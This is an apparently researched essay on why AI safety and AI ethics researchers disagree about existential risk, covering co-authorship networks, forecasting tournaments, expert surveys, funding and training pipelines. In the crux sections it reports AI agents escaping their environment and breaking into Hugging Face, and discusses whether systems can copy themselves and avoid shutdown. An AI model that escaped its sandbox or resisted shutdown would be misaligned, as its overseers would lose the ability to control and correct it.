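The two communities' papers can therefore become more alike even if their authors don't work together. For example, both communities may study the same new chatbot. One team checks whether users can talk it into explaining how to make a weapon, and another checks whether they can talk it into racist abuse. Both teams write about "jailbreaks", but they may never meet. This is consistent with the co-authorship results. Roytburg and Miller also put all six years into one network, so their figures can't show whether safety and ethics researchers work together more than they used to.

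The two fields still use very different methods. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects in studying or designing it, while safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor models by reading their written reasoning, a method that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found ethics researchers do not currently study. Both fields try to explain why a model did what it did, but ethics researchers mainly want to hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers mainly want to prevent the failure. One of the study's two researchers sorted all 3,550 papers from their titles and abstracts, so another reader might have placed some differently.

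### Inside AI safety

Neither study describes how AI safety researchers are connected to one another. Social science doctoral students at Columbia University tried to find out in *What holds AI safety together?*, a 2026 post in which they asked readers to check their data. They picked 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network.

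Elite universities are at the centre of the co-authorship network, as measured by their ties to other well-connected institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind are the three institutions that produced the most papers, but they are much less central because their researchers write more with their own colleagues.

The leading brokers are often people who have changed jobs. Authors with more than one affiliation make up less than 10% of the network but over 60% of its leading brokers. Most of them moved in mid-career. Some of this overlap is automatic, though. An author with only one paper in the set cannot be a broker, because all of that author's contacts are already tied to each other. Authors with two or more papers have also had a chance to change employer between papers.

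The students give the network of institutions an assortativity of 0.087. Assortativity is the homophily beyond chance as a fraction of the most there could be:

(observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

This measure is 0 when people mix at random and 1 when nobody works outside their own group. For Roytburg and Miller's authors it would be (0.831 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506), or about 0.66. The students take their own low figure as support for the idea that collaboration between different kinds of institution holds AI safety together.

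That is weak support, because a paper whose authors all work at Anthropic creates no tie between institutions, so the figure leaves out the inward-looking work the students found at the laboratories. *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks* (2022) also shows that assortativity can be zero when groups mix very unevenly. Suppose chance predicts five ties among companies and five among non-profits. If there are actually ten among companies and none among non-profits, and the number among universities matches chance, the two differences cancel out and assortativity is 0.

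The strength of a tie also depends on a choice of formula. Newman assumed that people on a long author list know each other less well, so he gave each tie from a paper with n authors a strength of 1/(n − 1). The students cite him for their method but use the square root of that value, which gives large teams more weight. On a paper with 26 authors, each tie has a strength of 0.2, five times Newman's 0.04.

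The sample is a bigger problem. The students wanted the papers that safety researchers themselves regard as essential, so they started from landmark papers and checked their list against the best posts on LessWrong, recommended reading from Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, a Harvard syllabus and a textbook. One reader replied that 200 papers was too few, since MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, had contributed to about 185 on its own.

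Fellowships might also make universities look more central than they are. A fellow may list the university where she is a doctoral student as her affiliation, even if her mentor works at a company. The students agreed that this could be distorting their results and said they would check. LessWrong helped to shape their current reading list, which makes it a poor place to look for ties between safety and ethics. The students also plan to compare their results with a larger and less selective set of papers.

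### What the literature on existential risk cites

Jehn and colleagues compared 3,437 documents that mention "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" using bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. Rare references count for more. If 500 documents cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, it adds only 1/500 to the link between any two of them, while a report that just two documents cite adds 1/2. This weighting makes sense because nearly everyone in the field cites the famous books.

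A program then grouped strongly linked documents. Jehn and colleagues discarded the irrelevant groups, including documents in which the "existential risk" was a patient's illness, and kept ten clusters. One covers AI, and a separate one covers transhumanism. Others cover climate change, pandemics, food security and governance.

None of the clusters corresponds to Oxford or Cambridge. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks and the 2018 Cambridge classification of global catastrophes are both in a cluster called "Foundations". This fits the account of the two institutes as closely related and differing mainly in emphasis. The AI cluster shares many references with "Foundations", probably because many of the field's early scholars were interested in AI.

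Bibliographic coupling is a good way to find out who takes part in a conversation, but it doesn't show which side they are on. Critics have to cite the work they criticise, so long-time opponents can have nearly identical reference lists. The AI cluster contains several papers arguing that the danger is overstated, along with work on near-term problems such as the use of AI in government offices.

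Authors in the United States and Britain contributed about 60% of the publications. Jehn and colleagues also found that many of the most prolific authors work at a few specialised institutes, which makes it hard for people in other countries to enter the field. The true concentration may be lower, because the study searched for two English phrases. Papers in Chinese would normally be missing, as would papers by ethics researchers who dislike the term "existential risk".

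### Blogs, mentors and beliefs

Much of the argument about AI risk takes place on blogs such as LessWrong and never appears in academic papers. Roytburg and Miller counted only conference proceedings. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded blog posts because the posts usually lack the catalogue information their analysis needed. The Columbia students used LessWrong to choose papers but did not map the discussions there. Yudkowsky, who has written far more posts than papers, would probably look like a minor figure in any of these networks.

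Papers are also a poor record of who taught whom. A doctoral supervisor is often a co-author, but the network does not distinguish that tie from any other. Commenting on a draft creates no tie, so the network omits Shane Legg's comments on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Friends and housemates are not linked either, unless they publish together.

Most importantly, none of the four studies surveyed people about their beliefs. Keywords, references and co-authorship can be poor evidence of opinions. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun wrote a review of deep learning together in 2015, so a co-authorship network links all three directly, even though LeCun does not share the other two's fears about AI.

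The four datasets also can't separate selection from influence, because none records what people thought before their first joint paper. They therefore can't be used to test the formal models of how ties affect belief, which assume that people learn from their contacts.

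## Does the disagreement last because the evidence is weak?

If the disagreement lasts because the evidence is weak, opponents' estimates of AI risk should move closer once they have studied the same material together. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American organisation that studies prediction, tested this in 2022 and 2023. Both times, the two sides finished almost as far apart as they had started.

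### The tournament and the eight-week argument

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It brought together specialists and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events such as elections a year or two ahead. It rewarded both groups for sharing persuasive arguments. The median AI expert put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

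Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before, and could not absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. FRI designed a smaller study partly to test this. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. A version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. The study ran in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 worried participants were recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

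Participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with an opponent, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

The participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this strictly, as either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people or an economy of under $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%.

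Even this small change may have had little to do with persuasion. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which had just come out. The sceptics' average estimate fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, while their median rose. FRI had also picked people for their extreme views, and extreme answers tend to be slightly less extreme when people are asked again.

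Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for their disagreement. Lasting disagreement is also not unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations in other fields said someone's beliefs had shifted, while 24% said nobody's had and most of the rest said it was complicated.

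### What the two sides agreed about

Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried participants. Their answers about the next thousand years were also fairly similar. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried participants a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make most people miserable in that time.

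The two groups disagreed about what happens after powerful AI arrives, and how soon. The worried participants' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The strict definition of catastrophe doesn't explain the difference, because the groups also disagreed about the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The sceptics' median was 1% and the worried participants' was 32%.

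Sceptics tended to start from the view that the world usually changes slowly. Worried participants started from the extinctions of animals such as mammoths and giant sloths that followed the arrival of humans, a cleverer species, on most continents. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary replied that this might not be a difference in temperament, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen. Another answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason to make them, and that an argument that fails to persuade people with a strong forecasting record probably isn't good enough. I think the second reply is a good reason for modesty, though the superforecasters earned their record on questions that resolved within a year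 or two.

### How much can one crux do?

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, or a group like it, would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48.

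An invented example with two forecasters shows why the figure is so low. Wendy puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. She thinks there is a 50% chance that testers will find these abilities by 2030, and would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 30% if they do and lower it to 20% if they don't. Sam puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the chance that testers will find the abilities by then at 30%. He would raise his estimate of catastrophe to 2.4% if they do and lower it to 0.4% if they don't.

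The gap between Sam's and Wendy's estimates is now 24 points. If testers found dangerous abilities, Sam's estimate would more than double, but Wendy's would rise by more points, so the gap would widen to 27.6. If testers found none, the gap would shrink to 19.6. If we take the chance of a finding to be 40%, halfway between their two guesses, the expected gap is 0.4 × 27.6 + 0.6 × 19.6 = 22.8 points, 5% smaller than it is now.

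If Wendy and Sam agreed about how likely the finding was, the expected gap between their estimates would not shrink. Someone who reasons consistently can't expect new evidence to raise their estimate on average, or they would already have raised it. So learning the answer to a question should bring two people closer on average only if they disagree beforehand about how likely each answer is. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters often made similar predictions about the next few years but still disagreed about extinction.

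Some questions mattered a good deal to one side. For at least half the people in each group, there was a question at least 5–10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a worried participant who puts the risk at 25% sees a one-in-five chance of a reassuring development, and would drop to 6.2% if it occurred and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Other questions sound important but don't change a person's forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's notes on its data, a participant called Eve gives a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but her 3% estimate of doom stays the same whether or not one does.

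Worried participants most wanted to know about progress in alignment research, while sceptics most wanted to know about new lethal technologies and about AI systems actually seeking power. Each group also expected to learn a lot from whether its own peers had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a trusted peer's change of mind suggests new information, although they can't rule out plain deference.

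Most of the crux questions have no official answer until 2030, but the one about METR looks closer to a yes than in 2023. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of its work on frontier models after its agents escaped their environment and broke into Hugging Face. Dean Ball, who heads "strategic futures" at OpenAI, has described the possibility of agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. The escape and break-in cover part of the question, but they don't establish that a system can keep itself running and copy itself while people try to stop it. Still, the sceptics had said that demonstrations would sway them where theory had not, and these incidents are the kind of evidence they asked for.

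### Are sceptics unfamiliar with the arguments?

Severin Field's survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which found the "tool" and "agent" clusters, seems to support the idea that sceptics just need to read more. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 replied. Of these, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

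Other links were weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so that knowledge accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

Familiarity could cause worry, but it could as easily result from it, since people who already fear AI look for the literature and people who think the topic is silly don't. Knowing the vocabulary is also partly a sign of belonging to a particular community, because few people come across "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if it were wiser, without spending time among his readers.

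In a small experiment within his survey, Field gave each participant a short text at random: a passage by Stuart Russell, one of two other warnings about the future, or a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Participants' views shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to distinguish from chance. A few minutes of reading is a weak treatment, and FRI's sceptics had a much stronger one. After a median of 80 hours, they knew the arguments well but still put the risk at about one in a thousand.

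The comparison between professions is the shakiest part of the survey. Field reports that 9.3% of respondents were safety researchers. That would be about ten of the 111 respondents, but his percentages for the four professions exactly fit a total of 86, which makes it eight. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them answered those questions. With a group of seven, one person switching from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would move the average by more than half a point on a five-point scale. Most of the safety researchers had also come through the same Cambridge fellowship, which supported Field's own research, so they may have picked up both the terminology and their concern about AI there.

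The clusters are less distinct than their names suggest. About 42% of respondents agreed that AI that outperforms humans is too far away to worry about, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% must have agreed with both.

### Facts, forecasts and values

The disagreement may last because the sides know the same facts but want different things, in which case no experiment would help. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong tested this on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview series with scientists and technology executives. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort the premises by type. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the others were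 resolved.

Yann LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with countermeasures keeping pace, as spam filters did with spam. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy expects systems that rewrite themselves and thinks humanity won't get a second chance after a mistake. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure.

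Across 7,477 pairs of arguments, the root disagreements looked like this:

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Disagreements over definitions make up the small remainder. The method can find conflicts over values when there are any. In arguments about AI companions, for example, about a third of the disagreements Koçak and colleagues found were over values, although that sample was small.

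The low figure for present facts complicates the idea that the disagreement lasts because the evidence is weak. It suggests that more data about today's systems will help only if people can also learn from it about systems that don't exist yet. Hinton and LeCun, for example, drew opposite lessons from the same break-in at Hugging Face.

The study is limited because about three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the guest never stated, and the models had to supply it. Values were among the premises that guests most often left out. The podcast also attracts people who like to talk about technology and the distant future. A researcher who thinks extinction is the wrong subject, and that a wrongful arrest last week matters more, disagrees about priorities, so she would add little to a comparison of arguments about how likely extinction is. The study therefore supports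 a claim about podcast guests who debate existential risk, and a weaker one about the split between AI safety and AI ethics.

### An evening at Harvard

New arguments do change some people's minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. The 89 people who answered both surveys picked a range for the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unhindered.

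The median answer rose from the range centred on 50% to the one centred on 70%. That sounds dramatic, but the ranges were 20 points wide in the middle of the scale, and the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. How far people moved depended on what they had heard before:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
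| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The two experts who lowered their estimates are too few to establish a trend. The contrast between newcomers and everyone else is clearer and fits FRI's result. An hour of argument moved people who had heard little of it before, while eight weeks barely moved people who already had an opinion.

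Before the talk, newcomers and experts in the audience gave similar estimates, which fits poorly with the theory that familiarity produces worry. But most people who choose to attend an evening talk on why AI will kill everyone are not typical sceptics. There was also no comparison group, and no later survey to see whether the change lasted. The organisers asked about familiarity only after the talk, so someone impressed by a new argument may have decided that they hadn't known much before. The speaker was one of the two people who wrote up the results.

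### How solid are the numbers?

The largest set of expert estimates comes from the 2023 survey of AI authors by Grace and her colleagues. In it, 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Their median estimate was 5%, and their average was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. Other respondents, chosen at random, estimated the chance of the same outcome resulting specifically from humans losing control of AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so many of these answers probably came from impressions formed on the spot.

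After Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%, Shendruk (2026) objected in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such a figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Readers indeed can't tell from a single percentage how much evidence supports it. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's CSET, proposes asking separately how strong the evidence is that a risk will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

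Suppose an analyst thinks the evidence gives 5% support to a catastrophe and 40% support to no catastrophe, and leaves the other 55% open. The catastrophe then has a belief of 5% and a plausibility of 60%, since only 40% of the weight counts against it. Two people who accept all of this could still report 6% and 50% when a survey requires a single number. They would seem to disagree sharply, although they read the evidence in the same way and differ only in how they allocate the open 55%.

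### Did 2025 and 2026 narrow the gap?

Forecasters probably got the timing wrong, as many expected AI progress to be much slower than it was. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but it happened in 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to a set of benchmark results that then occurred.

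These results should make anyone trust superforecasters less on the speed of AI. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, because FRI's sceptics already expected powerful AI this century. They cast more doubt on the sceptics' median date of 2450 for AI taking over as the main force in the world. Solving mathematics problems is not the same as running the world, but anyone who chose such a late date partly because technology usually spreads slowly now has some reason to reconsider.

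Even some people who doubt that a sudden leap is near expect enormous changes within decades. Ege Erdil thinks an intelligence explosion before 2029 is unlikely, but his median forecast for full automation is 2040. FRI's sceptics expected AI to become the main force in the world about four centuries later, though this is a different event, since machines could do all the work without being in charge.

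Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI authors, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047, but the median estimate of the chance of extinction stayed at 5%. Researchers could evidently shorten their timelines a great deal without becoming more afraid, at least before the incidents of 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar pattern in another profession. Most respondents expected something like artificial general intelligence within a few years, while a "sizable minority" feared a future outside human control.

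Several prominent people sounded more alarmed in September 2026, but most of them had been worried for years. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Their statements can't show that sceptics are changing their minds. Hinton and Bengio had already changed theirs by 2023, and LeCun still hasn't.

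Surveys of ordinary researchers are hard to compare. University College London surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two about equal, and 9% saw more risks. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from an open question in the survey that most researchers' main worry was not extinction. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

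A person can believe that AI will do more good than harm and still want it to arrive more slowly, so those two results don't necessarily show a conversion. The rise in support for caution is easier to see inside the companies. In July 2026, researchers at leading laboratories asked for government support in developing tools to "deliberately pace the frontier", according to Fortune (2026). In interviews reported in The Attack Surface, 20 of 25 people ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. People can support slowing AI down without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. Several of FRI's sceptics made the same point in 2023, when they said that even a 1% risk was far too high.

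Bayes' rule also helps explain why a dramatic year might leave opponents far apart. Suppose everyone agrees that the events of 2026 were ten times as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in one that isn't. Someone who began with a 0.12% probability of catastrophe should now be at about 1.2%, and someone who began at 20% should be at about 71%. The evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely in the world heading for catastrophe to bring the sceptic up to the worried participant's original 20%. Few events provide evidence that strong, and opponents rarely agree on how strong the evidence is.

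Evidence in AI arrives quickly, which is one of the marks of Collins's rapid-discovery science, and it has probably brought the forecast dates closer together. FRI could find out whether it is also affecting the estimates of danger by putting its old question to the same 22 people now, without waiting until 2030. If the sceptics' estimate has risen from 0.12% to several per cent and they give the summer's break-ins as their reason, weak evidence was a large part of why the two sides disagreed. If the sceptics have moved their date from 2450 to centuries earlier but haven't changed their risk estimate, faster progress alone is unlikely to settle the argument.

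## Do money and careers hold the positions in place?

Weeks of studying the same evidence barely changed the opponents' views in FRI's study, so perhaps people's jobs keep them from changing their minds. AI safety researchers mostly depend on companies and a few donors who worry about catastrophe, while AI ethics researchers rely more on universities and on foundations that care about justice. Money has clearly affected how many people work on each threat model, but there is much less evidence that it changes what they believe, partly because people usually choose their own employers.

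### A study of the AI safety community

In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began giving large sums to work on AI risk. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at Princeton, had noticed a tight-knit group interested in AI risk while she was a graduate student at Berkeley. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she wanted to find out how the money would affect the group. She and four colleagues published *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* in the journal First Monday in 2024.

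Ahmed and her colleagues call the group an epistemic community, meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: forecasting, research papers, prize competitions, and online community-building through forums and career advice. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their method as ethnography, based on observing forums, forecasting platforms and competitions.

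The study's main claim is that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student reads about AI takeover on a forum, gets career advice from people with the same worry, and later posts a safety paper where the next student will find it. A prize competition also attracts newcomers, and its judges decide which arguments are good. *Epistemic Norms* infers from the study that the community risks becoming a monoculture because it relies heavily on trust and reputation.

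Observing a forum can show that this loop exists but not whether people already held their views when they arrived. Ahmed and her colleagues also chose not to examine AI ethics in depth, so they cannot say whether AI safety is unusual. Their paper appeared in a special issue for work on power that had struggled to find a publisher. Its editors told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had often discouraged contributors from naming power, and that the contributors reviewed one another's papers for the issue. That may have been a sensible way to publish unpopular work, but it also meant that a small community was checking its own knowledge.

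On LessWrong, a link to the paper drew three comments, all about how hard its abstract was to read. Readers answered the charge of insularity more fully after a journalist made a similar case in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. One called the criticism a few years out of date, because training programmes now look for people outside the rationalist and effective altruist movements. Another told Transformer that most fellows at MATS, the mentoring programme, publish at mainstream conferences. Frazier (2024) had already argued in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that the community includes too many countries and professions to be dismissed as insular. These are fair points about who joins, but a community that recruits widely can still teach everyone the same threat model.

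### From a reading group to a laboratory

The organiser of a university reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* may have a grant from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The forum post *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that members of such groups sometimes skim the readings and leave believing the conclusions without understanding the arguments.

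Nina then takes a course from BlueDot Impact, which began as reading groups in Cambridge in 2021. She wants to do technical work, but BlueDot strongly recommends taking its AGI Strategy course before *Technical AI Safety*, so she learns why AI might be dangerous before she learns how to make it safer. For career advice she goes to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that grew out of effective altruism and lists jobs in AI safety.

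Next she applies for a week-long bootcamp with about 20 places. ML4Good (2026) seeks applicants who are motivated to make a difference in AI safety and have taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course. A student who finished the course unconvinced by the threat model is less likely to apply, and perhaps less likely to get in.

Finally, Nina wins a place at MATS. According to MATS, the autumn 2026 programme lasted ten weeks and gave each fellow $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and $8,000 a month for computing. Her mentor might work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, which covers earlier groups, reports that 63% of fellows had met a research collaborator through the programme, so MATS also creates some of the ties that appear in co-authorship networks. If she then joins a non-profit such as Redwood Research, the same foundation may have helped pay for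 her reading group, her fellowship and her salary.

Students more interested in policy can take a similar route. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*, 74 people took part in its three-month fellowship that year, and its alumni have gone to places including Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute.

Of roughly 330 people who took BlueDot's 2022 alignment course, 123 were later working more or less full-time on AI safety, and 18 of those had been doing so at the start. BlueDot estimates that only 20 of the other 105 are in the field because of the course, so about four in five would have entered it anyway. BlueDot raises money for its impact and has an incentive to report a higher number, which makes the low figure fairly credible. But the estimate relies on what people said about their own plans, and it concerns jobs rather than beliefs. *Where do AI Safety Fellows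 go?*, which describes a dataset of more than 600 fellows, calls the number who would have entered the field anyway the "golden egg" and admits that its author doesn't know how to find it.

Some people in the field want stricter screening of hires. In 2025 three researchers, including Ege Erdil, left the research group Epoch AI to found a company that aims to automate work. In *casebash's Shortform*, the forum writer casebash called such moves very damaging to trust, urged more care in hiring, and predicted that Epoch AI would find it harder to raise money. That hasn't happened. Coefficient Giving has since recommended $68 million for Epoch AI over three years, more than double what it gave in the previous four years.

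### The route into AI ethics

Ahmed's own career is an example of the other route. Princeton CITP lists a doctorate from Berkeley's School of Information, fellowships at two Stanford centres, work for the AI Now Institute, and fieldwork in Beijing on how companies and the government were building China's social credit system. After Princeton she moved to a centre on race and digital justice at the University of California, Los Angeles.

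A doctoral student like Ahmed learns to look for harm in the dealings between companies, governments and the people they judge. Examiners and reviewers reward careful evidence about systems that exist, and there is no superintelligence to study. A student who thinks extinction is the most important problem will probably look for another department, even if nobody in this one is hostile to AI safety. Conferences can also filter out critics of AI, since computer scientists may reject a paper they find too critical of their field.

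This training takes years rather than weeks, and several universities and funders have to approve of the student. Neither this training nor the AI safety route locks people in. Émile Torres, who coined "TESCREAL", spent ten years in the movements behind AI safety and now attacks it.

### Who pays for each community

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to AI safety of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and probably more than $1 billion in 2026. Most of the foundation's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

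*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* has compiled rough estimates for the main donors, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Six smaller funders | about 30 | about 50 |

Coefficient Giving's share falls from about 72% in 2025 to 56% in 2026. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the funders' shares. Dividing one by that sum gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated, which is about 1.8 for 2025 and 2.6 for 2026. The field is becoming less dependent on one donor, but its funding is still concentrated among very few. The figures count some money twice because some funders give to others on the list.

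The laboratories' own spending is harder to measure, because their safety researchers are ordinary employees and the companies don't publish comparable figures. The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its $250 million comes indirectly from the industry. Governments give much less in grants. One of Transformer's readers pointed to a £15 million round from the UK AI Security Institute, which could fund only half the projects it wanted to support. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists four places where mathematicians can apply for money, and the UK institute is the only government body among them.

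AI ethics has long relied on universities, public agencies and many foundations. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation and Amazon together promised up to $20 million for research on fairness in AI. The largest recent commitment comes from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations announced in October 2025. According to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, the coalition will spend $500 million over five years on democracy, education, culture, work and security. That averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Only part of the money will go to AI ethics research, because the coalition also wants to protect artists' work and improve schools.

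If all ten foundations gave the same amount and decided separately, this funding would be much less concentrated than AI safety's. But Fast Company Middle East's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI* reports that the foundations will make some grants together and others separately, with advice from the group. They have not published how much each will give, so the effective number of funders could be well below ten.

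Both sets of funders pay for work that fits their own threat models. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance offers grants, typically of $200,000 to $2 million a year, for work that reduces catastrophic risks from advanced AI. In *Closing the Gap*, bradleclerc gives the example of a researcher who wants to use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to find out how it encodes racial bias. The project may sound too concerned with justice for one funder and too technical for the other. bradleclerc goes too far in saying that such a researcher basically doesn't exist, since Roytburg and Miller found that half of the regular authors they studied had used keywords from both fields. But bradleclerc is probably right that researchers have to describe such work differently for different funders.

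Research fashions also follow money and jobs. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained why other academics had taken up one kind of interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." A researcher can change topics for these reasons without becoming more or less afraid of AI.

### What happened when FTX collapsed

Bankman-Fried's charity, the FTX Future Fund, opened in February 2022 and had committed about $160 million by September, though not all of it to AI. That month it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of AI risk in either direction. His company, FTX, went bankrupt on 11 November, before the fund could award any.

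The AI risk community seems to have grown after FTX's money was gone. If researchers had believed in AI risk because FTX paid them to, many should have lost interest. Some projects did shrink or close, and Open Philanthropy invited organisations that had lost their grants to apply to it for funding. Ahmed had wondered whether the community might dissolve by 2023, but in 2024 she told Hendrix that it was bigger than ever. Employment recovered too. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that about 400 people were working directly on existential risk from AI. In October 2026 Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact put the number working full-time to make AI go well at two to three thousand. The two estimates use different definitions, but that could hardly explain the whole increase.

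There is also no sign that views softened. The worried participants in FRI's study, most of them from the circles that had lost the money, gave high estimates in April 2023, five months after the collapse. However, nobody had asked the same people for estimates before the collapse.

The collapse is an imperfect test. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after the bankruptcy, and the resulting attention to AI could have hidden any loss of interest. Open Philanthropy was still making grants, so researchers had another rich donor who shared their worries. The fund had also existed for only nine months, while many of its grantees had been worried for years. So although the collapse counts against the idea that belief needs constant payment, it is weak evidence about whether a ten-year career gradually shapes what someone thinks. The closure of Oxford's institute in 2024 also counts against the need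 for constant payment, since many of its researchers carried on with similar work elsewhere.

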